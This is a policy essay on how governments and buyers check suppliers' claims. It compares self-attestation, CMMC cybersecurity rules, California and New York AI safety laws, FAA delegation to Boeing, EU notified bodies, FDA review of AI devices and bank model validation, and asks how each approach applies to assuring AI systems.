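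Reverse engineering, next on IEEE's list, works poorly on AI. An engineer can turn an ordinary program back into something like its source code and read it. In this example the supplier has kept the model's weights, and even if the ministry had them, it couldn't translate that vast set of numbers into readable instructions.

The ministry could check the model better by giving the same reports to its existing analysts, or to a rival model, and looking closely at every disagreement. IEEE considers it unlikely that two independently built programs will contain the same error. This is less safe to assume of language models, which often learn from much of the same text, so two models may agree because they are wrong in the same way. Human analysts are a better comparison for the most important reports, though far more expensive.

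If none of this is enough, IEEE allows the checker to fall back on a combination of circumstantial evidence, such as past test results, documents and engineering judgement, provided the project recognises the remaining risk and plans for it. For the ministry, this could mean using the model only to sort reports by urgency, with an analyst still reading each one.

All these techniques need skilled people, whom governments often lack. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), a study from CETaS and Imperial College London, found that various factors were limiting both the supply of AI assurance and the demand for it. According to a summary by techUK, a trade body, defence and security organisations want assurance partly because they need to assess AI providers' claims, and they turn to third parties partly because they are short of skilled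 staff. So the shortage that leads governments to buy AI from industry also leaves them less able to check it. Hiring an outside firm helps, but the government still needs someone who can tell a good assurance report from a bad one.

A buyer's power to demand access is greatest before it signs the contract. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that standard defence contracts don't secure the data rights and continuing assurance that AI systems need. It recommends that the ministry write both into its contracts, build its own testing capacity, and support a market of trusted third parties. For the model that summarises reports, such a contract might require the supplier to give notice before any update, allow the ministry time to repeat its tests, and give a cleared outside evaluator access to material that the supplier won't show the ministry.

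How much a supplier will concede depends on how badly it wants the sale. The Navy could insist on a second laboratory for Trident because it was the only customer and the software would not have existed without the Navy. A defence ministry is one customer among many for a general-purpose model, and a supplier may prefer losing the contract to sharing its weights. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an opinion article, warns that a ministry that can't identify an AI system's failures for itself has to rely on the vendor. The ministry can reduce that dependence by choosing a model with downloadable weights, even a somewhat less capable one, because its own staff can then test a fixed version for as long as they like.

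## What happens when suppliers vouch for themselves?

A defence ministry can pay a second team to check the software in a missile, but it can't pay to inspect every company that stores its drawings. The Pentagon has more than 200,000 suppliers. For ordinary requirements, governments often rely on self-attestation. The government publishes a requirement, the supplier signs a statement that it complies, and the government punishes the supplier afterwards if the statement was false.

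Letting suppliers vouch for themselves is quick and cheap. A supplier can start selling as soon as it has signed its declaration, and its own staff, who know its systems best, do the checking. Responsibility is also clear, because the supplier can't blame an inspector for missing something.

Self-attestation works only under certain conditions. The requirement has to be precise enough that a claim to meet it can be plainly false, and the supplier has to be able to find out whether it complies. Somebody needs the power and the staff to check the claim afterwards. The penalty must outweigh the gain from lying, even after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. Because the check comes late, the harm from a false claim should be fixable with money or repairs.

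### The Pentagon's 110 requirements

The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules show what happens when some of these conditions are missing. Its contractors hold a lot of information, such as technical drawings, that isn't secret but would help an enemy. Since the end of 2017, a standard contract clause has required contractors to protect this information by following NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US standards agency. For example, a company must limit who can log in, keep records of what users do and encrypt sensitive files.

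At first a contractor vouched for itself by accepting the contract. It could also count as compliant if it had a written plan to fix whatever was missing, so a company with large gaps wasn't necessarily lying. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found widespread failures to take basic security measures, including requiring strong passwords, using multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and fixing known weaknesses. The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking these measures before they awarded the work.

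An interim rule that took effect on 30 November 2020, according to the Federal Register (2024), then required Pentagon contractors to assess themselves and report a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203. A score is much easier to prove false than a general promise to comply, which makes it easier to punish a company that lies.

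### MORSE Corp

MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts contractor that worked for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, which implied a few minor gaps worth six points in all. In July 2022 a consultant the company had hired told it that the true score was −142, which meant it was missing requirements worth 252 of the 313 points a company can lose.

According to the Justice Department, MORSE left its reported score of 104 in place until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 MORSE agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. A whistleblower had started the case and received $851,000 of the settlement.

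The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for federal money. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* that the law covers "reckless disregard" for the truth as well as deliberate lies. An executive therefore can't escape liability by signing without checking. A company can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

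Whether $4.6 million is enough to deter others depends on how much a false score is worth. Fuentes and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, cite an estimate that a small business would spend $148,200 in the first year to meet the requirements. If a company gained only that saving, a 4% chance of paying $4.6 million would be enough to make lying unprofitable. But a good score can also win contracts. If a false score brought in $2 million of profit, the chance of being caught would have to be above 43% to deter the company.

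Nobody knows how likely a contractor is to be caught reporting a false score, but the chance is probably low. The Justice Department announces only a few cybersecurity settlements each year, and the Pentagon has tens of thousands of contractors with sensitive information. MORSE's outside consultant found the problem and told MORSE, but the false score stayed up for another 11 months. The consultant's check didn't prevent this because the consultant reported only to the company.

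### Adding outside assessors, then suspending them

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in early 2020 to catch such cases before it awarded a contract. After industry complained, it issued a simpler version in 2021 that reduced five levels to three and let more companies assess themselves. The final version began appearing in contracts in November 2025.

MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, supported the programme during the rulemaking. It called in-person, independent audits a "fundamental necessity" for making sure contractors did what their contracts already required.

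The table's description of the rule comes from Mondaq's *DoD Publishes Final Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Rule*, and the current position comes from the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

| Level | What the company handles | Requirements | Assessor under the full rule | Assessor now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year | The company, every year |
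| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | For most contracts, an outside firm every three years | The company, every three years |
| 3 | The same, for especially important programmes | 110, plus some from a stricter list | Government assessors every three years, after an outside firm has certified Level 2 | Suspended |

A senior company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies. At Level 2, a company can pass with some gaps if it closes them within 180 days.

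The Pentagon planned to phase this in. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026, and Phase 3 would have added the government's Level 3 assessments a year later, DefenseScoop reported. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 and the later phases.

A task force then had 60 days to review the programme. On 9 September the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said officials were still sorting through industry's comments. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase 2 was still on hold at the start of November, so the Pentagon was again relying on self-assessment, with government inspections in selected cases.

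Davies gave two main reasons for the suspension. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) quotes her as saying the programme imposed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially on small businesses. She also said there were too few assessors to do the work by November.

The shortage of assessors was real. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that there were around 100 assessment firms and that experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands. The Pentagon's 2024 rule had estimated that about 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment. With 100 firms and a three-year cycle, each firm would have to complete about 257 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day. Phasing in the requirement would have spread out demand at first,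 but not enough to make this easy. The suspension also makes the shortage harder to fix, since few people will train as assessors for a requirement that may never return.

The argument about cost is weaker than it looks. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, reports estimates from the federal Small Business Administration that compliance costs about $593,800 for a company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. Dropping the outside assessor saves about 35%. Most of the rest goes to meeting and documenting the requirements, which contractors have to do either way. A company that had truthfully reported a high score should already have spent much of that money. So some contractors who say they can't afford to comply may be admitting that their earlier statements were wrong.

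But the remaining 35% is about $205,000, which is a lot for a machine shop with twenty employees. The shop may stop working for the Pentagon, and having too few suppliers would cause problems even if the supply chain were safer. The Pentagon's estimate for an outside assessment is about half that amount, at $105,000, or $35,000 a year over the three-year cycle.

The decision drew protests. Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer who led the programme in its early years, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*. The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, called self-attestation a failed method. It has an obvious interest in certification, but the inspector general, who had no such interest, found much the same thing in 2019.

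Newer evidence on the accuracy of contractors' scores comes mostly from vendors. Two of them, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, published surveys of defence contractors in August 2026. Both sell help with compliance, so they benefit if contractors feel unprepared. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) found that the two surveys gave a consistent picture, which its headline sums up. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors were doubting their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. Despite the vendors' interest, a contractor's admission that its score may be wrong is more believable than a boast about it, for the same reason that a developer's report of its own accident is believable.

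The threat of punishment does less against honest mistakes than against fraud, because suppliers can't disclose problems they haven't noticed. Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that outside assessors had been finding breaches of export-control law that the companies themselves didn't know about.

Some contractors are continuing with outside certification anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a Redspin survey already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Redspin is an assessment firm, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors. But contractors have a good reason to continue, because the signed statements still carry the same legal risk, and an outside assessment is useful evidence that the executive who signed took care.

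The task force asked industry whether self-assessments improve cybersecurity in practice. It received 997 responses to its questions, according to *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems. The respondents' opinions are a poor way to settle this. The Pentagon could learn more by sending its own inspectors to a few hundred randomly chosen contractors and comparing the inspectors' scores with those the contractors had reported.

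### Software and cars

The US government tried a simpler form of self-attestation for the software it buys. After hackers broke into federal agencies through an update to software from the company SolarWinds, a 2021 executive order required agencies to buy only from companies that develop software securely. From 2024, suppliers attested to this on a standard form signed by the chief executive or an authorised delegate. The signatory stated that the company protected the computers on which it built its software, tracked where the software's components came from and checked for vulnerabilities. A supplier could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside firm.

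A knowingly false statement on the form could be a crime, but parts of the form were hard to violate. One asked for a "good-faith effort" to keep source code trustworthy, and it would be hard to prove that a company had made no such effort. The government could also do little to check suppliers' statements, since agencies received the finished software and never saw how it was built. In January 2025 President Biden ordered suppliers to submit supporting evidence and the federal cybersecurity agency to check it. President Trump cancelled those requirements in June.

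The White House budget office then withdrew the government-wide requirement in January 2026, calling the policy unproven and burdensome. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, and can still ask for the form. It is fair to call the policy unproven, but the government had cancelled the checks that might have shown whether the statements were true.

Self-attestation has lasted much longer in the American car industry. Since the 1960s, US law has required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), buys some vehicles from dealers and tests them, but it doesn't approve models before they go on sale. If a model fails, or has a safety defect that the standards don't cover, NHTSA can force the manufacturer to recall every one it sold and fix them for free. Fines can exceed $100 million.

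Cars suit this arrangement better than software development does. The standards describe tests that anyone with the equipment can repeat, such as crashing the car into a barrier at a set speed and measuring the forces on a dummy. The regulator can buy the same car as any customer, without the manufacturer's permission or knowledge. If a fault turns up, the manufacturer can usually find the owners and repair their cars.

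The weakness of relying on penalties is that people may be hurt first. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that could explode and throw metal at the driver, and for years it gave carmakers false test data. The inflators have killed more than two dozen people in the United States and led to the country's largest recall, of about 67 million inflators. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion.

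In the European Union, a carmaker needs a national authority's approval before it can sell a new model. The authority relies on tests that an approved technical service carries out or witnesses, and then checks that the factory keeps building the car to the same design. This should catch some faults before anyone buys the car, but it is slower than self-certification and can fail if the carmaker knows exactly what the test involves.

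Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the standard emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. The cars had passed the emissions approval that both Europe and the United States require before sale. University researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, so advance approval had not removed the need for surprise checks later.

It's hard to tell which system makes cars safer, because death rates on American and European roads differ for many other reasons, including speed limits, vehicle size and how far people drive. But both systems depend on somebody being able to test cars after they go on sale.

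### What AI developers state about themselves

The safety frameworks that AI developers promised at the 2024 Seoul summit were voluntary. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, now requires such frameworks from the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027.

| | What the developer must state | Who can check | What a false statement costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
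| Voluntary frameworks | Whatever it chooses | Nobody has a right to | Mainly reputation, though general laws against deceiving customers or investors may apply |
| SB 53 | How it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks; a report on each new frontier model; serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days | California's attorney general can sue; employees have legal protection if they report problems | Up to $1 million per violation |
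| RAISE Act | A similar framework and reports; serious safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; New York's attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Most of the duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must say in its framework how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it then does, how it protects the model's weights, and how it uses outside evaluators. In its report on each new model, it must also say how far outsiders took part in the assessment, though it may report that they took no part.

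The biggest change is that SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. When xAI dropped its commitment to outside tests of its safeguards in 2025, it broke no law specific to AI. A large developer that materially changes its framework must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

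The developer still writes the framework. The Pentagon's contractors all have to meet the same 110 requirements, while an AI company can choose its own thresholds and wording. This gives the company a reason to promise little or to be vague. The European Union's AI Act also lets many providers assess their own high-risk systems, but against requirements set out in the law.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyberattack abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one couldn't, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The law helped by requiring OpenAI to publish its framework, since the Midas Project would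 otherwise have had nothing to compare the release with. But the decisive question was what the model could do, and outsiders had to rely heavily on OpenAI's own tests to answer it.

Neither state routinely sends anyone to repeat such tests. California's attorney general can investigate and sue, but needs a reason to suspect wrongdoing. Companies there may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. New York's new office may be a stronger check, since it will have staff assigned to the subject. Illinois will go further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028.

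Employees are therefore the most likely source of a case, as they were with MORSE. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report it internally. But the law doesn't offer them a share of the penalty. The whistleblower in the MORSE case received $851,000, but an AI researcher who reports a false statement may be risking a very well-paid career without any such reward.

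The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. MORSE, a much smaller company, paid more than four times California's maximum fine per violation. A court could find several violations at once, and a developer caught lying about safety might also lose customers or face lawsuits from investors. But if delaying a major model by a month would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a $1 million fine adds little reason to wait.

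Larger fines wouldn't help with risks that the developer doesn't understand. A contractor can find out in an afternoon whether its staff need a second proof of identity to log in, but an AI company may test a model for weeks and still not know whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This is fair to the company, but it means a sincere and badly mistaken assurance may bring no fine.

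Correcting a mistake can be easier with AI than with cars. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it for everyone within minutes. But once the developer has released the weights, it cannot recall the model, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using it.

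## How do aviation, medicine and banking check what manufacturers and model builders claim?

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and bank models require more than a supplier's assurance, but they rarely pay for a second team to redo all the checks. Instead, the maker produces most of the evidence and someone else reviews it, usually before the product goes into use. The fields differ in who reviews the evidence and what the reviewer can do if it is inadequate.

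| | Who produces the evidence | Who reviews it | What the reviewer can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliners (US) | The manufacturer | The regulator, and employees of the manufacturer who act for it | Refuse to approve a design or an individual aircraft |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer | A government regulator in the US; for riskier devices in Europe, a private firm called a notified body | Demand more data, or refuse authorisation |
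| Bank models | The bank's own developers, or a vendor | A separate team in the bank, which auditors and government examiners check in turn | Restrict the model or reject it |

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new American airliner. Each aircraft built to that design then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA delegates much of this work to manufacturers under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) scheme. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Before the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had roughly 1,500 members, supervised by an FAA office of a few dozen people.

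The scheme uses the people who know the aircraft best and lets the FAA's own engineers concentrate on the riskiest parts. But it is close to what IEEE calls internal IV&V, because the unit's members judge their colleagues' work on the government's behalf while Boeing decides their pay and promotion.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor showed that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The House Transportation Committee (2020) investigated for 18 months. Its main themes included production pressure on Boeing's staff, the company's concealment of crucial information from the FAA, and conflicts of interest among the employees who acted for the agency.

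Boeing withheld, among other things, a simulator result in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing had no duty to share this result with the FAA or its customers. The committee still called the omission "inconceivable and inexcusable" and argued for a legal duty to disclose.

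The committee also documented several cases in which Boeing's delegated employees, called authorised representatives, kept safety information from the FAA. One representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee.

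FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). So the 737 MAX might have had the same faults even if government employees had done every review.

Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, which is a reason to look for other evidence. Boeing provided some on the most serious point when it admitted, in a 2021 agreement that deferred a criminal prosecution, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

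### What Congress changed, and what it left alone

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without the pilot's input, and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for knowingly hiding this information. The FAA must approve each new member of an ODA unit for airliners. The law protects members' right to talk to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work can be fined. The FAA also can't delegate approval of a new critical design feature until it has examined the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

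These changes deal with most of what went wrong on the MAX, but the representatives still work for the manufacturer. The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit in a way that made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back the job of issuing certificates for individual aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the FAA and Boeing taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA found similar production quality in both sets of weeks and let Boeing issue all of these certificates from 20 July 2026. As Airways points out, this authority covers aircraft coming off the production line, not approval of the MAX or 787 designs.

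Taking alternate weeks was a sensible experiment, and it gave better evidence than a promise to do well. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and if both sets of inspectors would miss a fault, comparing their findings can't reveal it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts that should have held it were missing. The FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself at the time, but an inspector at the end of the line couldn't see behind the cabin wall, and Boeing had no record of the work in which its staff had removed the bolts. The FAA now plans for its inspectors to spend more of their time earlier in manufacturing, where they would have a better chance of catching such a mistake.

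### The breast implants that matched their paperwork

A notified body in the European Union is a private firm that a national authority has approved to assess medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays it. For high-risk devices such as implants, the notified body examines the manufacturer's design file and quality system, the set of procedures for making every unit the same way.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, and sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. In 2010, French health inspectors visited its factory after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. The inspectors discovered that PIP had been fraudulently filling implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017).

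TÜV Rheinland visited the factory regularly but announced its visits, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. PIP had submitted an acceptable design but was making something else, and a closer reading of the design file could not have revealed this.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that it could have detected the fraud by reviewing PIP's business records, making unannounced visits and testing the implants, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The records could have helped because a company that buys too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sells must be using something else. Comparing purchases with sales is cheaper than laboratory testing, and it is harder for a manufacturer to cheat than a review of documents it wrote for the reviewer.

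The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a notified body had no general duty under the rules then in force to do any of these things. However, if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether it did. The court also confirmed that the notified body's role is to protect the people who use the devices, but left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages from it (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

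National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable, so a patient's chance of compensation depended heavily on where she sued. Schmitt lost in Germany, but a French commercial court had found the firm liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. After several appeals in separate French cases, a Paris court held in 2021 that the firm had been negligent.

Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the case heavily influenced the EU's new rules on medical devices. The regulation the EU adopted in 2017 requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least every five years and to test product samples or check them during production.

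Buyers of AI face a similar risk that the product differs from the one in the documents. A developer could send a carefully prepared version to its assessor and sell a cheaper one under the same name. But surprise sampling is much easier with an AI service than with breast implants, because an assessor can open an ordinary customer account and repeat part of the test without telling the developer. This would reveal a large difference in behaviour, though not a difference in training data or internal safeguards.

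### How good is the evidence behind authorised AI devices?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices itself. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA can ask for more data, but this route often doesn't require a new trial on patients.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the manufacturer reported only retrospective studies, which run the software on records or images collected earlier. The summaries for 93 devices didn't report testing at more than one site. This is a serious omission because accuracy can vary widely between hospitals, as it did for Epic's first sepsis model.

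A larger study, *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, 2024), looked for published clinical evidence on 521 authorisations and found none for 226 (43%). Manufacturers or researchers had tested 148 prospectively (on patients who arrived after the study began), and 22 of these tests were randomised trials.

Lee and colleagues (2025) compared such gaps with later recalls. By late 2024, 60 of the 950 AI devices in their sample had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalled devices often had no clinical validation. The missing studies did not necessarily cause the recalls, since companies that skip trials may cut corners elsewhere too.

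These studies measured only the public evidence, but the FDA also sees confidential material, so its reviewers may have known more than the summaries show. A retrospective study can be enough for a simple product, such as software that measures the width of a blood vessel on a scan. It is much less convincing for a system that gives doctors advice, because the benefit depends on whether they follow good advice and ignore bad advice. A hospital that sees "FDA-cleared" on an AI product knows that a competent outsider accepted the manufacturer's evidence, but often can't tell whether anyone has tried the product on patients.

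### How a bank checks its own models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much an investment is worth and how much money to hold against losses. The agencies that supervise American banks don't test all of these models. For 15 years, they relied on the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which described how a bank should check them itself. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

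The main principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. Under the guidance, these people need an incentive to find problems, so they should generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result. They also need the competence to understand the model and enough influence to make others act on what they find.

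Suppose a bank's trading department wants a new model to estimate its possible losses. Before anyone uses it, an independent validation team from another part of the bank reads the developers' documents, questions their assumptions and checks whether their data resemble the bank's own business. The team makes small changes to the inputs to see whether the estimate changes sharply, and compares the results with those of another model. The developers may do some of the testing, but the validation team has to review those tests critically and add its own.

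If the team finds a serious fault, the bank shouldn't use the model until the developers have fixed it, except under tight restrictions. Once the model is in use, the team compares its predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicts that the department will lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. In a year of 250 trading days, there should be two or three such losses. If there are ten, something is probably wrong, because with a correct model, ten or more would occur in fewer than one year in 3,000 (assuming that one day's loss doesn't make another more likely). The team also looks for clusters of such losses, which can mean that the model reacts too slowly when markets change.

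The team should also record how often staff override the model, since frequent overrides suggest it needs improving. The guidance warned banks not to rely on users to complain. Traders are less likely to question a model when its errors work in their favour.

A bank's internal auditors check whether validators did their work on time and had the right incentives. An auditor who helped validate models shouldn't help assess the whole system. Government examiners can then review the bank's work. The guidance recommended tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, which addresses a conflict of interest more directly than anything most AI developers have announced.

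The same principles applied to models from vendors. A bank was supposed to require evidence of how the vendor developed the model, the vendor's test results and a clear statement of the model's limitations. If the vendor wouldn't reveal its code, the bank had to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others. The bank also had to track the results on its own customers and have a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the product.

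### Separate reviewers can still give way

In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted a new model of trading risk, which the bank's separate model review group had approved. The model cut the office's reported risk from $132 million to $66 million. JPMorgan later found that staff copied data into the model's spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the markets look calmer than they were. The office went on to lose more than $6 billion.

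The traders' very large position and the failure of several other controls also contributed to that loss, but the case is a good example of what the 2011 guidance warned about. The office had a reason to welcome a model that made its trades look safer, and it pressed the reviewers to finish quickly. The reviewers were organisationally separate from the office but didn't have enough influence to refuse.

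### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance drops much of the detail but keeps effective challenge, and still calls for reviewers with expertise, standing and "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity".

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
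| Banks | All that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Any quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Complex quantitative methods, including some AI, but not generative or agentic AI |
| Review | At least once a year | As often as suits the model |
| Vendor's evidence | Banks should require evidence of development and testing | Banks should develop an understanding of the model, though the vendor may withhold code, data and methods |
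| If a bank doesn't follow it | Examiners treated it as a statement of what they expected | No criticism for that alone, though unsafe practices can still bring action |

There were good reasons for some of this. An annual review of every minor model takes time that validators could spend on the dangerous ones, and a small bank may not have anyone qualified to do it. The agencies also judged that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on where the validators sit in the organisation. That is true but incomplete, because a bank's management can check where validators sit more easily than how rigorous they are, and JPMorgan's reviewers failed because they were under pressure.

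The agencies left out generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must still choose suitable controls for them as part of their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the revision, said the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that by June regulators had begun asking about that use in routine examinations.

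In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order's name for AI. The OCC suggests stricter controls and more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. It notes that a simple program with permission to make payments can be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, and the other two agencies did not issue it. The OCC prepared the document with AI's help, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

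The OCC would also let banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks for systems that change quickly, give different answers to the same question or rely on a vendor's updates, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. Changing the scope and frequency makes sense, but rapid change is a weaker argument for less independence, because a reviewer with three days to decide is more likely to give way to the people who want the update than one with three months. If separate reviewers are too slow, the bank could let them work beside the developers but keep their managers and budget separate, as in IEEE's integrated form.

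### Can reviewers keep up with AI?

All these arrangements depend on the product staying much the same after the review. An airliner's design takes years to approve, and the manufacturer then builds to it for decades. OpenAI released o3 publicly four months after previewing it, and the model had already changed enough to score differently. If a bank takes eight weeks to validate a model that its vendor updates every six weeks, the bank will never be using a version it has finished checking.

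Since 2022, US law has offered a partial solution by allowing the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer specifies what it may alter, how it will test each change and what result the new version must achieve. It can then update the device within those limits without another full review. This works well for software that finds tumours on scans, because the manufacturer can keep a fixed set of scans and require every version to do at least as well on them. It works less well for a general-purpose model, where an update that improves answers to medical questions might also make the model easier to trick into revealing private records.

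A buyer can do something similar without a regulator. The hospital could repeat its own trial of the record summariser after each update, using 300 records that it keeps secret from the seller. A fall in acceptable summaries from 96% to 92% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance, treating the two rounds as independent, but a fall to 94% would not. Using the same records each time lets clinicians look directly at the summaries that got worse. As with the defence ministry's model, the contract has to allow time for this before each update.

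Reviewers also need a standard for judging evidence. In aviation, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should normally be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and an FAA engineer can reject a calculation that doesn't meet this target. There is no agreed limit on how often an AI system may give dangerous advice, and no agreed method for measuring how often it does, so a reviewer who objects may only be able to offer a different opinion.

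The banking approach is probably the easiest to apply to AI. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to choose several tests that suited the model, and some of the methods it included work without the vendor's code. A bank can, for example, reword a customer's question to see whether a chatbot's advice changes. Outcomes are harder to use. A trading model's prediction proves right or wrong the next day, but somebody has to read the original record to decide whether a summary is good, which is slow and requires judgement.

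A bank's validators also have less power than the FAA or the FDA. They can only stop their own bank from using a model, whereas either agency can stop a manufacturer from selling a product anywhere in the country by refusing to approve it. Hundreds of banks may each carry out the same partial check on the same vendor's model without access to its training data, and the vendor can ignore any one of them. A single reviewer acting for all the banks could demand more and would cost less overall, but its mistakes would affect every bank at once.

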